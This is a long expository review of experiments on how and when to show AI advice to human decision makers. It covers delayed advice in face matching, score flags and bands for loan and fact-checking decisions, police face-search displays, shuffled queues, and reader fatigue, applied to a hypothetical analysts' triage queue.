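*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on more selective forms of delay. Adults in Germany with no special training judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. A real face-matching model's answers were right for 92.5% of these pairs. Participants knew that the model could be wrong, but not how often, and they never learned whether their own answers were correct.

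In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs, the AI's advice was on the screen from the start. For the other half, people could press a key to see it, and they did so for only 26.5% of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. With optional advice, the odds of a correct answer were 13% lower when the AI was right and about 40% higher when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on only 12 of the 160 pairs, though, so that gain could be chance.

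People usually followed the verdict when they asked for it, more often than when the screen showed it by default. This makes sense if they asked because they were unsure. It also means that making advice optional does little to protect analysts from a wrong score on difficult items, where they need protection most.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict. A percentage for how similar the faces were was either shown with it or available on request. When they had to ask, they did so for 12.6% of the pairs. They asked more often when the verdict was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%), so they had some sense of when to be suspicious. But after asking they were less likely to follow the AI, which made them less accurate where the AI was right. The optional percentage did not improve accuracy overall.

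The third experiment comes closest to delayed disclosure. Eighty-six people judged 40 pairs with no advice, 40 with the AI's verdict on the screen, and 40 in which they answered first and, if the AI disagreed, saw its verdict and had to answer again. Both forms of advice helped. People got 93.2% right when the verdict appeared only on disagreement, slightly above the AI's own 92.5%, but not reliably better than when the verdict was always visible.

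Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed and selective advice can reduce over-reliance, at the cost of more under-reliance. The first experiment fits that description reasonably well. The third doesn't, once all the pairs are counted. Their percentages imply the following numbers of mistakes in every 1,000 pairs:

| | Verdict always visible | Verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 56 | 40 |
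| Gave the same answer as the AI when it was wrong | 21 | 28 |
| All mistakes | 77 | 68 |

Selective advice led people to reject the AI less often when it was right and to end up agreeing with it more often when it was wrong. Looking only at the pairs where advice appeared gives the opposite impression, because everyone who saw selective advice had just given the contrary answer and so agreed with the AI less often than people who saw advice for every pair.

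In 19 of the 28 cases in which people ended up sharing the AI's mistake, they had already made the same mistake on their own. Advice appeared only when the AI disagreed with them, so nothing prompted them to look again. Participants knew this, so seeing no advice may even have reassured them. A triage system that alerts the analyst only when it disagrees would likewise miss every report that both wrongly dismiss.

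In every 1,000 pairs, participants and the AI disagreed on 154, and the AI was right on 98 of those. Participants switched to the AI's answer on 58 of the 98, and on only 9 of the 56 where they had been right. Someone who never switched would have been right about 88% of the time, and someone who always switched would have matched the AI's 92.5%. Participants did slightly better than both because they could partly tell good advice from bad. They were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted correct advice.

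### How far experts move on a scale

Yes-or-no judgments show whether people switch, but not how much the AI influences them. Rosbach and colleagues measured this in an experiment with pathology experts, who made their unaided estimates at least two weeks before they saw the AI's. A statistical model of the final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Because of the two-week gap, the experiment didn't test delayed disclosure, but the weights are still useful for comparison.

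The researchers also report an average reliance of 0.51, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary weight of advice. They used a different formula:

|final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The two formulas give the same result when a person moves part of the way toward the advice, but not when a person moves away from it. Someone who starts at 20%, sees 80% and finishes at 10% has a weight of advice of −0.17, but scores 0.125 on the second measure. Experts' judgments of the same image two weeks apart will also vary a little without any advice, and the second measure counts that variation as reliance. The AI's true influence was therefore probably somewhat less than 0.51.

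Reliance was higher when the experts had only ten seconds per image (0.54, against 0.48 without a limit), and lower among more experienced experts. In the model, the difference between those with under five years of experience and those with over fifteen is about 0.18. If an agency assigns its newest analysts to the triage queue and gives them a quota, they will probably follow the score more than its senior staff would.

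With the AI's advice, the estimates' typical error fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12. But pathologists also use these estimates to decide whether a sample has enough tumor cells for DNA sequencing, which requires about 25%. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the advice moved an expert's estimate across that cutoff, correcting 29 decisions and making 38 wrong. Advice can thus make estimates more accurate but yes-or-no decisions slightly worse, if many items lie near the cutoff. Analysts who forward every report above some level of importance would face the same risk.

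### Why the studies disagree

One explanation is that the machines differed in how often they were wrong. Delay protects people from bad advice and deprives them of some of the benefit of good advice. Let a be the accuracy that delay costs when the machine is right, b the accuracy it gains when the machine is wrong, and e the machine's error rate. Delay improves overall accuracy if:

e > a ÷ (a + b)

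For the veterinary radiologists, delaying the AI's output lowered accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. Delay would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and it was wrong 6% of the time. Showing the output immediately was better for accuracy, although the margins of error make the one-third threshold very rough.

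The invented queue is different. Suppose the screen labels the top 100 reports "relevant" and the next 100 "not relevant". The labels are wrong for 88 reports in the first group and 4 in the second, or 46% of the 200. If analysts responded as the radiologists did, delaying the labels would lead to about two fewer correct judgments on the 108 correctly labeled reports and nearly four more on the other 92. Almost all of that gain would come from avoiding false alarms rather than recovering relevant reports, so an agency that cares mainly about missed reports would see little benefit.

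The error rate also helps explain why people sometimes do better when they see the machine's prediction first. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) showed people clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each promise to share a prize and then secretly choose to split it or steal it. Viewers predicted the choices poorly, and a simple algorithm did significantly better. In the main experiment, participants watched 20 clips, and the algorithm flagged four of them as very likely to end in "steal" or "split". Flags shown before the clip made viewers' predictions more accurate, while flags shown afterward had much less influence and no significant effect on accuracy. When people judge poorly and the machine does better, a design that makes people less likely to follow the machine also makes them less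 accurate.

But this can't be the whole explanation. The face-matching AI was rarely wrong, yet judging first neither helped nor hurt overall. Everett and colleagues' assistant scored 87% on its own, well above the unaided physicians, but the physicians' total scores were similar whether they judged first or saw its answer first.

Expertise explains even less of the variation in results. Physicians did best with delayed advice in one study and slightly better with immediate advice in another. For lay people, timing made no difference on deepfakes, a large difference on game-show clips, and a difference on criminal cases that disappeared once they saw the wrong advice.

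A third possibility is that the recorded first judgment itself becomes an anchor. The clearest sign of this comes from the veterinary radiologists, who changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional findings after seeing the AI's output, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. That was too few, because the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. The delayed group's final answers differed from the AI's on about 11% of findings, and the AI was about four points more accurate. Since exactly one side is right in a disagreement over a yes-or-no question, the AI alone must have been right on roughly 7.5% of all findings and the radiologists alone on 3.5%. "Right" here means agreeing with the majority of 10 to 13 other radiologists, who often differed among themselves, so the AI's true share may be lower.

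The odds were similar in the face-matching experiment, where the AI was right in 64% of the disagreements, but those participants switched 44% of the time. The screen design may be one reason. When a face-matching participant disagreed with the AI, the screen showed that one conflict and required a new answer. The radiologists saw the AI's output on all 33 findings at once, had to look for the conflicts themselves, and could move on without addressing any of them. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and many of their radiologists spent little time on the AI's output.

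Other evidence shows that people can stick to their own rankings. In a 2024 study that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy describe, restaurant inspectors ranked the restaurants they wanted to visit and then received an algorithm's ranking. They were two-thirds as likely to inspect a restaurant on the algorithm's list as one on their own list. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tabulate 13 earlier studies. All nine that gave advice before people had formed a judgment found that it influenced them, and none of the four that gave it afterward did. The studies also used different tasks and algorithms, so something other than timing could explain the contrast.

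People sometimes revise a judgment after recording it. In a 2022 study cited by Rosbach and colleagues, general practitioners who estimated patients' cancer risk gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of about 0.54. Adjusting a number may be easier than reversing a yes or no, because it doesn't require admitting a mistake. An analyst who first records "60% likely to matter" may therefore make better use of a score than one who first records "not relevant".

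## Is it better to show only part of the score, or none?

Besides delaying the machine's score, a designer can change how much of it the analyst sees. The screen can show the exact number, a band such as "high", "medium" or "low", or a flag for whether the score is above a cutoff. It can also show the score for only some reports, or for none.

Bands and categories are already common. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) reports that some American courts receive a defendant's pretrial risk on a six-point scale, and that the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac run software that sorts loan applications into categories such as "Refer" and "Ineligible". Designers often choose the cutoffs by rule of thumb.

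Economists call this merging of scores coarsening. It removes information, so it can't help a person who uses information perfectly, because that person could already ignore any unhelpful detail. Hiding part of a score can therefore help only if people misuse the full score, either by following it too closely, as rank anchoring implies, or by not following it closely enough. Two experiments tested these displays directly, and in both, people followed the machine too little.

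### A yes-or-no flag for loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong begin with a loan specialist who must approve or deny an application. The specialist forms an impression by reading it, and the machine supplies a score, the chance that the applicant will repay on time. Someone who knew only the score should approve whenever it is above this cutoff:

cutoff = L ÷ (G + L)

Here G is what the lender gains by approving an applicant who repays, and L is what it loses by approving one who doesn't. If the two are equal, the cutoff is 50%.

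A designer rarely knows what the specialist thinks of a particular application. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that in that case the cutoff above is close to the best place for a yes-or-no flag, if moving it slightly barely changes who follows the flag and if the applications on which specialists follow the flag are about as promising as the rest.

A flag that shows only whether a score is above or below a cutoff can help because it groups borderline scores with stronger ones. Suppose a specialist has doubts about an applicant and gives the machine's score too little weight. A score of 55 may not persuade the specialist to approve, even though approval is the better choice. Learning only that the score is above 50 might, because the score could also be 80 or 95, so the case looks stronger. The specialist knows the cutoff, so the flag isn't deceptive. In theory, a flag can also help a specialist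 who trusts the machine too much. One who would wrongly approve at 45 may deny after learning only that the score is below 50.

In the experiment, 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years in the field, judged simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, which included details such as income, time in the current job and credit scores. The researchers told them how the model worked and how well it performed. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five displays, in random order, and earned ten cents for every correct decision.

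| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and exact score | 69.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

The flag at 50, the cutoff the theory recommends, beat the exact score by four points and the unaided specialists by six. The margin of error on each gap is about three points, so the advantage over the exact score could be small. That advantage shrinks to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications each specialist saw. The flags at 30 and 70 did no better than showing nothing, so the benefit of a flag depends on where the cutoff is set.

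Specialists also decided about three seconds faster per application with the flag at 50 than with the exact score. Over 200 reports, that would save an analyst about ten minutes. When offered a choice of display, 69 specialists chose the exact score, 45 a yes-or-no flag and 35 no AI at all, so a designer who hides the number need not expect most users to object.

This experiment gives no evidence that a flag would correct an analyst's tendency to defer too much to a high rank. The specialists gave their own impressions too much weight, and the flag helped by getting them to defer more. The model had access to everything in the application, and the specialists' impressions added nothing to its score, so their best strategy was to follow the model every time, which would have been right 82% of the time. Dreyfuss and Hoong were planning further experiments in which people know something the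 machine doesn't, as an analyst often does.

### When to automate, show or hide

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) gives a more general method for choosing a display. It covers tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The machine gives a probability, x, that the statement is true. The scores must be calibrated, which means that 70% of the statements scored 70% are true.

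The method needs one curve, V(x), the chance that a person answers correctly after seeing the score x. The machine alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If that is higher than V(x), the designer should let the machine decide. Otherwise the person should decide, and the shape of the curve determines how much of the score to show.

In the team's first experiment, people were right about 73% of the time when the score was 24%, and 79% of the time when it was 81%. In a batch with equal numbers of each, people who see the separate scores get about 76% right, while people who see only the average, about 52%, get roughly 63% right. Showing the separate scores is therefore better here, and also wherever the curve of accuracy against score is convex (bends upward).

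Merging scores is better where the curve bends the other way, which can happen if a precise score makes people work less. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise predictions cut people's effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise AI. The case for withholding a score is strongest for tasks like that one, where people could find useful information themselves but a precise score makes them less likely to look for it.

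To estimate the curve, the researchers asked 1,501 Americans in July 2024 to judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. The screen showed a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a link to a Google search. People did better than GPT-4o when its score was between 33% and 69%. At a score of 50%, which is no better than guessing, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better by following GPT-4o.

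In September 2024, about 2,000 other people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five designs. The last row of the table shows GPT-4o alone.

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without scores | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with exact scores | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with three bands | 72.5% |
| Machine decides confident cases, people decide the rest without scores | 74.7% |
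| Machine decides confident cases, people decide the rest with scores | 74.9% |
| Machine decides everything | 73.3% |

The bands were 0–40%, 40–68% and 68–100%, and the screen showed the average for the band (24%, 57% or 81%). Participants did as well with these averages as with the exact score. The last two designs that involved people also performed practically equally, so hiding GPT-4o's score on the statements where it was unsure made almost no difference. Hiding the score on every statement lowered performance by about 3.5 points, so nearly all the benefit of showing scores came from the confident ones.

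The method assumes people respond only to the probability a message conveys, not to its wording or the spread of scores behind it. It predicted the accuracy of all five designs to within 1.6 points. Its largest error was on the design without any scores, where people did better than predicted, probably because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also easier for people. The method had predicted that hiding every score would lower accuracy by 6.2 points, well above the actual drop. An agency that used this method to estimate the loss of accuracy from hiding scores might also overestimate it.

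Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement scored 100% than on one scored 50%, but this did little harm to the quality of their own evidence. Overrating that evidence hurt their accuracy more. Of the statements they declared certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. By contrast, a 2023 study that two of the three researchers also worked on found that professional radiologists had sound confidence in their own readings but gave the AI too little weight. Analysts are professionals too, so they may behave more like the radiologists, but the comparison rests on one study of each group.

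### Why one experiment favored hiding detail

The loan specialists did better with a flag than with the exact score, while the fact-checkers did equally well with bands and exact scores. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that the two groups had access to different information. Fact-checkers could look things up and find information the model didn't have. The specialists had only a subset of the model's information, and the assumption behind the MIT method fails when a person's information overlaps with the model's. The displays also differed, since a yes-or-no flag pushes people harder toward one answer than a band labeled 57% does.

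*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) finds conditions under which a designer can withhold detail and still lead a biased person to the best possible decisions. But biased use of information is hardest to correct in the decisions where that information is most valuable, so a display is most likely to fall short on the reports where the score is most useful.

A 2022 model that Dreyfuss and Hoong describe offers a separate rationale for showing only some scores. In the model, people incur an extra penalty if they reject the machine's recommendation and turn out to be wrong, so a designer can do better by giving a recommendation only when the machine's confidence is high. An analyst who closes a highly ranked report and later has to explain why is in a similar position. Hiding the score on uncertain reports removes the recommendation that the analyst would have to reject, though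 an analyst who knows the rule will infer from the blank space that the machine's confidence was low. Under this rule, whether the score appears depends on the score itself, whereas in the face-matching experiments described earlier, the timing of advice depended on users' requests or disagreements.

### A band in the invented queue

In the invented queue, the top 100 reports include 12 relevant ones and the next 100 include 4. Suppose the software replaces each score with a label, either "about 12 in 100 are relevant" or "about 4 in 100 are relevant", and shuffles the reports within each group of 100 to hide their ranks.

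An analyst then opens a report and finds the detail from the earlier example, which is ten times as common in relevant reports as in irrelevant ones. The chance that the report is relevant depends as follows on what the analyst knew beforehand:

| Report's rank | Exact rank known | Band known | Only the 8% average known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 58% | 58% | 47% |
| 101–180 | 28% | 29% | 47% |
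| 181–200 | 34% | 29% | 47% |

With bands, the analyst's answer is at most five points from the one the exact rank would give. With no score, it is off by 11 to 19 points. The two labels therefore preserve most of the useful signal while preventing the analyst from treating the report at rank 3 as more important than the one at rank 90.

This example favors the bands because it spreads the relevant reports evenly across the top 100. In a real queue they would probably thin out gradually. If the first 50 reports held 7 relevant ones and the next 50 held 5, the exact rank would give 62% and 53%. The band would give 58% for both, which is still closer to each figure than 47%.

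Bands create a problem at their edges. The reports at ranks 100 and 101 may have nearly the same score, but the labels lead the analyst to 58% for one and 29% for the other. The veterinary radiologists in the previous section reported findings noticeably more often just above the AI's 60% cutoff than just below it, so people may well respond to band edges too.

A band edge does less harm at the point where the right action changes, and the loan formula gives that point. If the benefit of finding a relevant report is nine times the harm of a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%, which falls between the two bands. If the benefit is 49 times the harm, the cutoff drops to 2%. Every group in the top 200 is above that, so a flag at the cutoff wouldn't help the analysts tell those reports apart.

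The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to open a report at all. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a decision maker who must spend effort to start a review. The best advice focuses on the points where review starts or stops being worthwhile, and it blurs small differences between scores elsewhere. An analyst with time for 200 reports needs to know whether a report should be among them.

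### Does hiding the score waste information?

If the machine judges better than the analyst, hiding its score seems to remove the best evidence on the screen. The fact-checking experiment supports this objection to hiding every score. It gives little support for the same objection to showing score bands or hiding scores only on uncertain cases, since neither measurably reduced accuracy.

The experiments also show that people don't always use a displayed score well. The loan specialists with the exact score were 12 points less accurate than the model alone, and their two-point gain over unaided specialists could be due to chance. Fact-checkers who saw GPT-4o's scores on every statement were slightly less accurate than GPT-4o.

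Better machines widen this gap. Agarwal and colleagues combined their 2024 curve with scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, the model was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements, and probably on more, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors they checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. They predict 83.0% accuracy if people decide every statement while seeing the model's scores, and 86.7% if people decide only the 13.9% of statements on which they are expected to beat the model. The wasted-information objection is therefore, if anything, a stronger argument for letting the machine decide the clear cases than for showing people a more detailed score.

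Automation looks much less attractive when relevant items are rare. The MIT experiment counted every mistake equally. By that measure, a machine that dismissed all 200 reports the analysts open in the invented queue would be right about 184 of them, or 92%, without finding a single relevant report. An analyst who recognized 15 of the 16 relevant reports and raised 20 false alarms would be right about only 179, or 89.5%. The method allows for other goals, so before using it, an agency would have to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one relevant report.

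The cutoff at rank 200 already automates part of the queue in this way by dismissing 800 reports unread. Among the reports that analysts do read, a person who knows a source's history can add something to the score, as the fact-checkers did with their searches. Hiding the scores of those reports would also give the agency a record of unaided judgments, as delayed disclosure does, which could help it notice when the machine has become less accurate. Neither experiment's accuracy figures include that benefit.

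### Score settings in police face searches

In American police face searches, the agency's software presets can determine whether a confidence score appears beside each face on the candidate list, according to a 2019 affidavit published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The lists often include scores, according to a 2023 NACDL article. Presets also control how many faces appear. The New York Police Department's system returned 200 or more, and one police department charged a person who had been 319th on its list.

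A face search generally has two settings, the number of matches to return and the minimum similarity for inclusion, according to Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025). Clearview AI's system set the confidence level at 99.6% and did not let users change it, according to a test document from the company (Clearview AI, 2019).

Scores are often hard to interpret. Depending on the system, an officer may see a percentage, a star rating or a number such as 535 with no stated maximum. According to the affidavit, a score of 99% does not mean a 99% chance that the two photographs show the same person. Hiding such a score withholds less useful information than hiding a calibrated probability would, because the officer has no sound way to weigh the score.

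The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, comes closest to explaining an agency's choice about how much of the score to show. In 2017 its search tool, Amazon's Rekognition, returned up to five ranked faces with a similarity above 50%, according to Route Fifty's *How One Law Enforcement Agency Is Using Facial Recognition to Identify Suspects* (2017). The office's systems analyst, Chris Adzima, said the face with the highest score usually wasn't the best lead, according to another Route Fifty article (2017). By 2019, more than 150 officers were running over 1,000 searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*. Deputies no longer saw a confidence figure and received five possible matches for every search, even when the system was far from certain, the Daily Herald reported. Amazon told police in its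 guidelines to use only results with 99% confidence.

The office told Gizmodo that the score played no part in its decisions and that identifying suspects was "a human-based decision-making process". This explains why the office set no minimum score, but it doesn't address anchoring, which the display was poorly suited to prevent. If the five faces still appeared in order of similarity, deputies kept the cue that influenced the fingerprint examiners. They also lost the scores, which could have shown them when even the best candidate was a poor match.

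Raising the minimum score would have caused the system to miss more true matches. Patrick Grother, who tests face recognition for the US government, said that police could use lower thresholds if staff verified the results, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). A band would have suited this purpose, because deputies would have seen one warning to be careful on any search whose best candidate scored poorly, without a number attached to each face.

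## Does shuffling the order help?

The score bands in the last section already relied on shuffling, which keeps a report's position in the batch from revealing its rank. The fourth report in a shuffled batch could be ranked 4th or 190th. Hiding rank this way matters because position swayed the fingerprint examiners more than the score did.

Shuffling also separates a report's rank from when analysts read it. Over a working session people get tired, speed up or become stricter. In a sorted queue everyone reaches rank 190 near the end, so these changes always affect the same reports. Shuffling doesn't prevent the changes, but it spreads them over reports of every rank. If the software shuffles separately for each analyst, the changes also affect different reports for each person.

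### The cost in the invented queue

Shuffling can lead analysts to miss relevant reports, depending on how much of the queue the software shuffles and whether the analysts finish it. The table shows how many relevant reports they open on average before they stop.

| Reports opened | Sorted queue | Top 200 shuffled | All 1,000 shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 150 | 13.9 | 12 | 3 |
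| 200 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Shuffling the whole queue discards the ranking, and no plausible improvement in judgment could make up for that loss. Shuffling only the top 200 loses nothing if analysts finish the batch.

If they stop after 150 reports, they have opened three-quarters of the shuffled batch and, on average, 12 of its 16 relevant reports. In sorted order, they would have opened all 12 relevant reports in the top 100, plus 50 of the 80 reports ranked 101 to 180. Those 50 would include about 1.9 relevant reports (3 × 50/80).

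A loss of 1.9 reports is large compared with what shuffling could gain. Suppose analysts recognize 90% of the relevant reports they open, but in a sorted queue rank anchoring makes them dismiss every relevant report below rank 100. If they stopped at 150 in the sorted queue, they would find 90% of the 12 relevant reports in the top 100, or 10.8. If they stopped at 150 in the shuffled batch, they would also open 12 relevant reports and find 10.8. So even in this extreme case, shuffling would not help analysts who stop at 150.

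Shuffling also delays the relevant reports that analysts do find. The 16 relevant reports in the top 200 appear at about position 76 on average in sorted order and at about position 100 in a shuffled batch. If each report takes three minutes, analysts reach the average relevant report more than an hour later, which matters when a tip concerns something about to happen.

### Does random order slow people down?

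Sorting could also make people faster, because seeing strong examples early teaches them what to look for. Researchers who evaluate search engines have disagreed about this for two decades. They collect the pages that search systems return for a set of queries, then have people judge whether each page is relevant. TREC, an American evaluation program, ordered the pages by document number so that judges couldn't tell which ones the systems had ranked highly. NTCIR, its Japanese counterpart, started with the pages that many systems ranked highly, so that judges would quickly learn what a relevant page looks like.

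Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, compared a random order with the sorted NTCIR order. (The paper corrects an earlier journal article because a major bug had spoiled its results.) They hired 24 computer science students to judge pages for 160 queries, with about 202 pages per query, which is close to the number of reports the analysts have time for. Eight students judged each page, four in random order and four in sorted order, for a total of 259,000 judgments. The students didn't know that two orders were being compared.

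Students averaged between 14 and 15 seconds per page in both orders. But those with a sorted list reached their first highly relevant page after about 164 seconds on average, compared with 308 in random order. This comparison covers only the 32 queries with usable timings for every group, and one slow random-order group accounts for much of the gap.

The pattern was the same for people who knew exactly what they were looking for. For a 2023 follow-up, *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote 50 queries about their own interests and judged the pages themselves. Each of the seven researchers got both sorted and random lists, without being told which was which. They took 25.7 seconds per page in sorted order and 27.4 in random order, which could be chance. They found their first relevant page after 80 seconds in sorted order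 and 121 in random order, a difference unlikely to be chance.

Shuffling should therefore add little or nothing to the time analysts spend on each report, though reports take longer to read than web pages, so the effect of order could differ. Analysts lose time because they reach the good reports later, which is the delay already calculated for the invented queue.

### Does the order change the verdicts?

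The students agreed with one another about equally in both orders. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.433 in random order and 0.423 in sorted order. Both values are low, so the students disagreed a good deal about what was relevant.

The two orders can produce similar levels of agreement but different verdicts. Sakai and colleagues used each group's judgments to rank 36 search systems, then measured how alike the rankings were, with 1 meaning identical. On a standard measure of search quality, rankings from two random-order groups had an average similarity of 0.89, and rankings from two sorted-order groups 0.92. When one group used random order and the other sorted order, the average fell to 0.84. Three of the four quality measures showed a reliable drop of this kind.

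The groups labeled about the same number of pages relevant, so the order affected which pages they chose. The researchers conclude that judges working from the top of a sorted list tend to favor the pages that many systems ranked highly. Analysts who drift toward the machine's top-ranked items would be doing much the same thing.

This is an imperfect test of anchoring. The two orders differ in where each page appears, how tired people are when they reach it, and which pages come just before it, and the experiment can't separate these causes. It also doesn't show which set of verdicts was better, because it had no independent correct answers. The students saw no scores, and nobody told them that the order meant anything. Analysts who know that a machine sorted their queue have more reason to defer to position, so the effect on them could be larger.

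The follow-up experiment shows why agreement is a poor test of a queue's design. Two other groups, students in Japan and professional labelers in China, judged all the pages in sorted order. The table covers the pages that the query's author had marked relevant.

| Order in which the author worked | Pages the author called relevant | At least one of the two others called the page irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
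| Sorted | 1,592 | 383 (24%) |
| Random | 1,587 | 613 (39%) |

People agreed more when they had all worked from a sorted list. This doesn't prove that sorting improves quality, because people who share a bias toward the top of the list will also agree more. An agency that wants independent judgments should expect somewhat more disagreement when it starts shuffling.

The gap is less certain than it looks. The authors judged different queries in the two orders, 25 in each, and the random-order queries may have been harder to judge. The order made little difference on the pages the authors called irrelevant, where both other judges called 12% relevant in one order and 13% in the other. Agreement calculated query by query didn't differ reliably between the orders either.

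The professional labelers spent 41 seconds on each page, about twice as long as the students in Japan, and their verdicts tended to be closer to the authors'. Sakai and colleagues conclude that judges' motivation and training may matter more than the order of the pages. An agency may improve judgments more by setting quotas that leave enough time to read each report than by shuffling the order.

### Fatigue and changing standards

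The largest experiment on reading order comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine every woman's mammograms and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. Readers work through batches of a few dozen women. If they tire and miss more cancers toward the end, two readers who follow the same order will be tired for the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the two readers would find more cancers if one of them read the batch in reverse order.

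Software at 46 screening centers randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering 1,194,147 women, to have their two readers work in either the same order or opposite orders. Neither the readers nor the trial's statistician knew which arrangement a batch belonged to.

| | Same order | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.17% | 4.14% |
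| Disagreements between readers | 3.48% | 3.43% |

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. The researchers had hoped to find one more cancer for every 2,000 women, and the margin of error rules out a gain that large. The result was the same in the 16 centers whose software kept the second reader from seeing the first reader's decision.

This trial tests only fatigue. The mammograms were not ranked. Each batch contained those taken on one machine in one day, so an early place did not indicate a higher risk of cancer, and reversing the order removed no cue about risk. The trial therefore provides no evidence against rank anchoring or against the usefulness of shuffling a ranked list.

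It did show that readers' standards change as they work. Over 40 cases, the share of women a single reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, while the share of cancers the reader detected hardly changed. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed the same readers through unbroken sessions of up to 200 women. They estimated a recall rate of 4.66% at the start, 3.99% at the 40th woman and 3.24% at the 200th. Readers also sped up, from 74 to 55 seconds per woman.

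Reversing the batches helped identify the cause of the change. Readers going forward and readers going backward met the same women at different points in a session, and both groups became less willing to recall women as they went on, so the change must have come from the readers and not from the women at the end of the list. In signal detection terms, their threshold for recall rose while their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue stayed about the same. They missed no more cancers and sent fewer healthy women for unnecessary tests.

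A rising threshold can do harm. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women in which readers also became more cautious, and detected about 5% fewer cancers over the first 100 cases. The English team warns against assuming its own result holds for other kinds of work. Analysts choose their own pace, as the readers did. But relevant reports are about nine times as common in the analysts' top 200 as cancers were among the women, and analysts seldom learn which reports they wrongly dismissed.

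In a sorted queue read in one session, a rising threshold would be highest for the reports at ranks 181–200, which their rank already puts at a disadvantage. Shuffling would spread it evenly. But fatigue alone is a weak reason to shuffle. Suppose an analyst's chance of recognizing a relevant report falls steadily from 90% at the first report to 70% at the 200th, and that rank has no influence of its own:

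| Relevant reports recognized | Sorted | Top 200 shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 12 in the top 100 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| Of the 4 in the second 100 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Total | 13.2 | 12.8 |

Shuffling treats the two groups of reports equally, but the analyst finds slightly fewer relevant ones overall, because sorting had put most of them where the analyst was freshest. Shuffling is justified only if position sways judgment, as it did for the fingerprint examiners.

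The trial also gives rare evidence of how busy professionals respond to an unfamiliar order. In the opposite-order group, 13% of the women were not examined as the trial intended, compared with 7% in the same-order group, mainly because readers in both groups departed from the order on the screen. Some readers complained that a reversed list forced them to reverse the paperwork too. An agency whose analysts keep notes or source files in score order would face the same complaint.

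### How one report affects the next

Shuffling doesn't stop earlier decisions from influencing later ones, because reviewers still read reports one after another. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, studied 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers of applications to a graduate program at a large American university. Reviewers could read the files in any order. The longer a reviewer had gone without favoring an applicant, the less likely they were to favor the next one (a correlation of −0.25).

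That figure probably overstates how much one decision affects the next. If one reviewer favors half of applicants and another favors one in ten, most long runs of rejections will come from the stricter reviewer, whose next decision is also likely to be a rejection. The correlation would then be negative even if earlier files influenced neither reviewer. Reviewers who chose to read similar applicants together would produce the same pattern.

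The researchers could not ethically experiment on real applicants, so they ran the experiment with 90 crowd workers, who read product reviews and said whether each product interested them. With the order randomized, the correlation was −0.22, almost as strong as among the admissions reviewers. The workers did not choose their own order, so that cannot explain the correlation, but differences in strictness between workers could.

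Better evidence comes from a program that tracked each worker's recent answers and picked the next review to offset their influence. In the more successful of two versions, the correlation shrank to −0.15. The share of answers that matched the review author's rating rose by more than seven percentage points. Strict and lenient workers took part under both arrangements, so differences in strictness are less likely to explain this change. But only some workers completed sequences of both kinds, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. The author's rating is also a loose standard, since a person can reasonably have no interest in a book that someone else loved.

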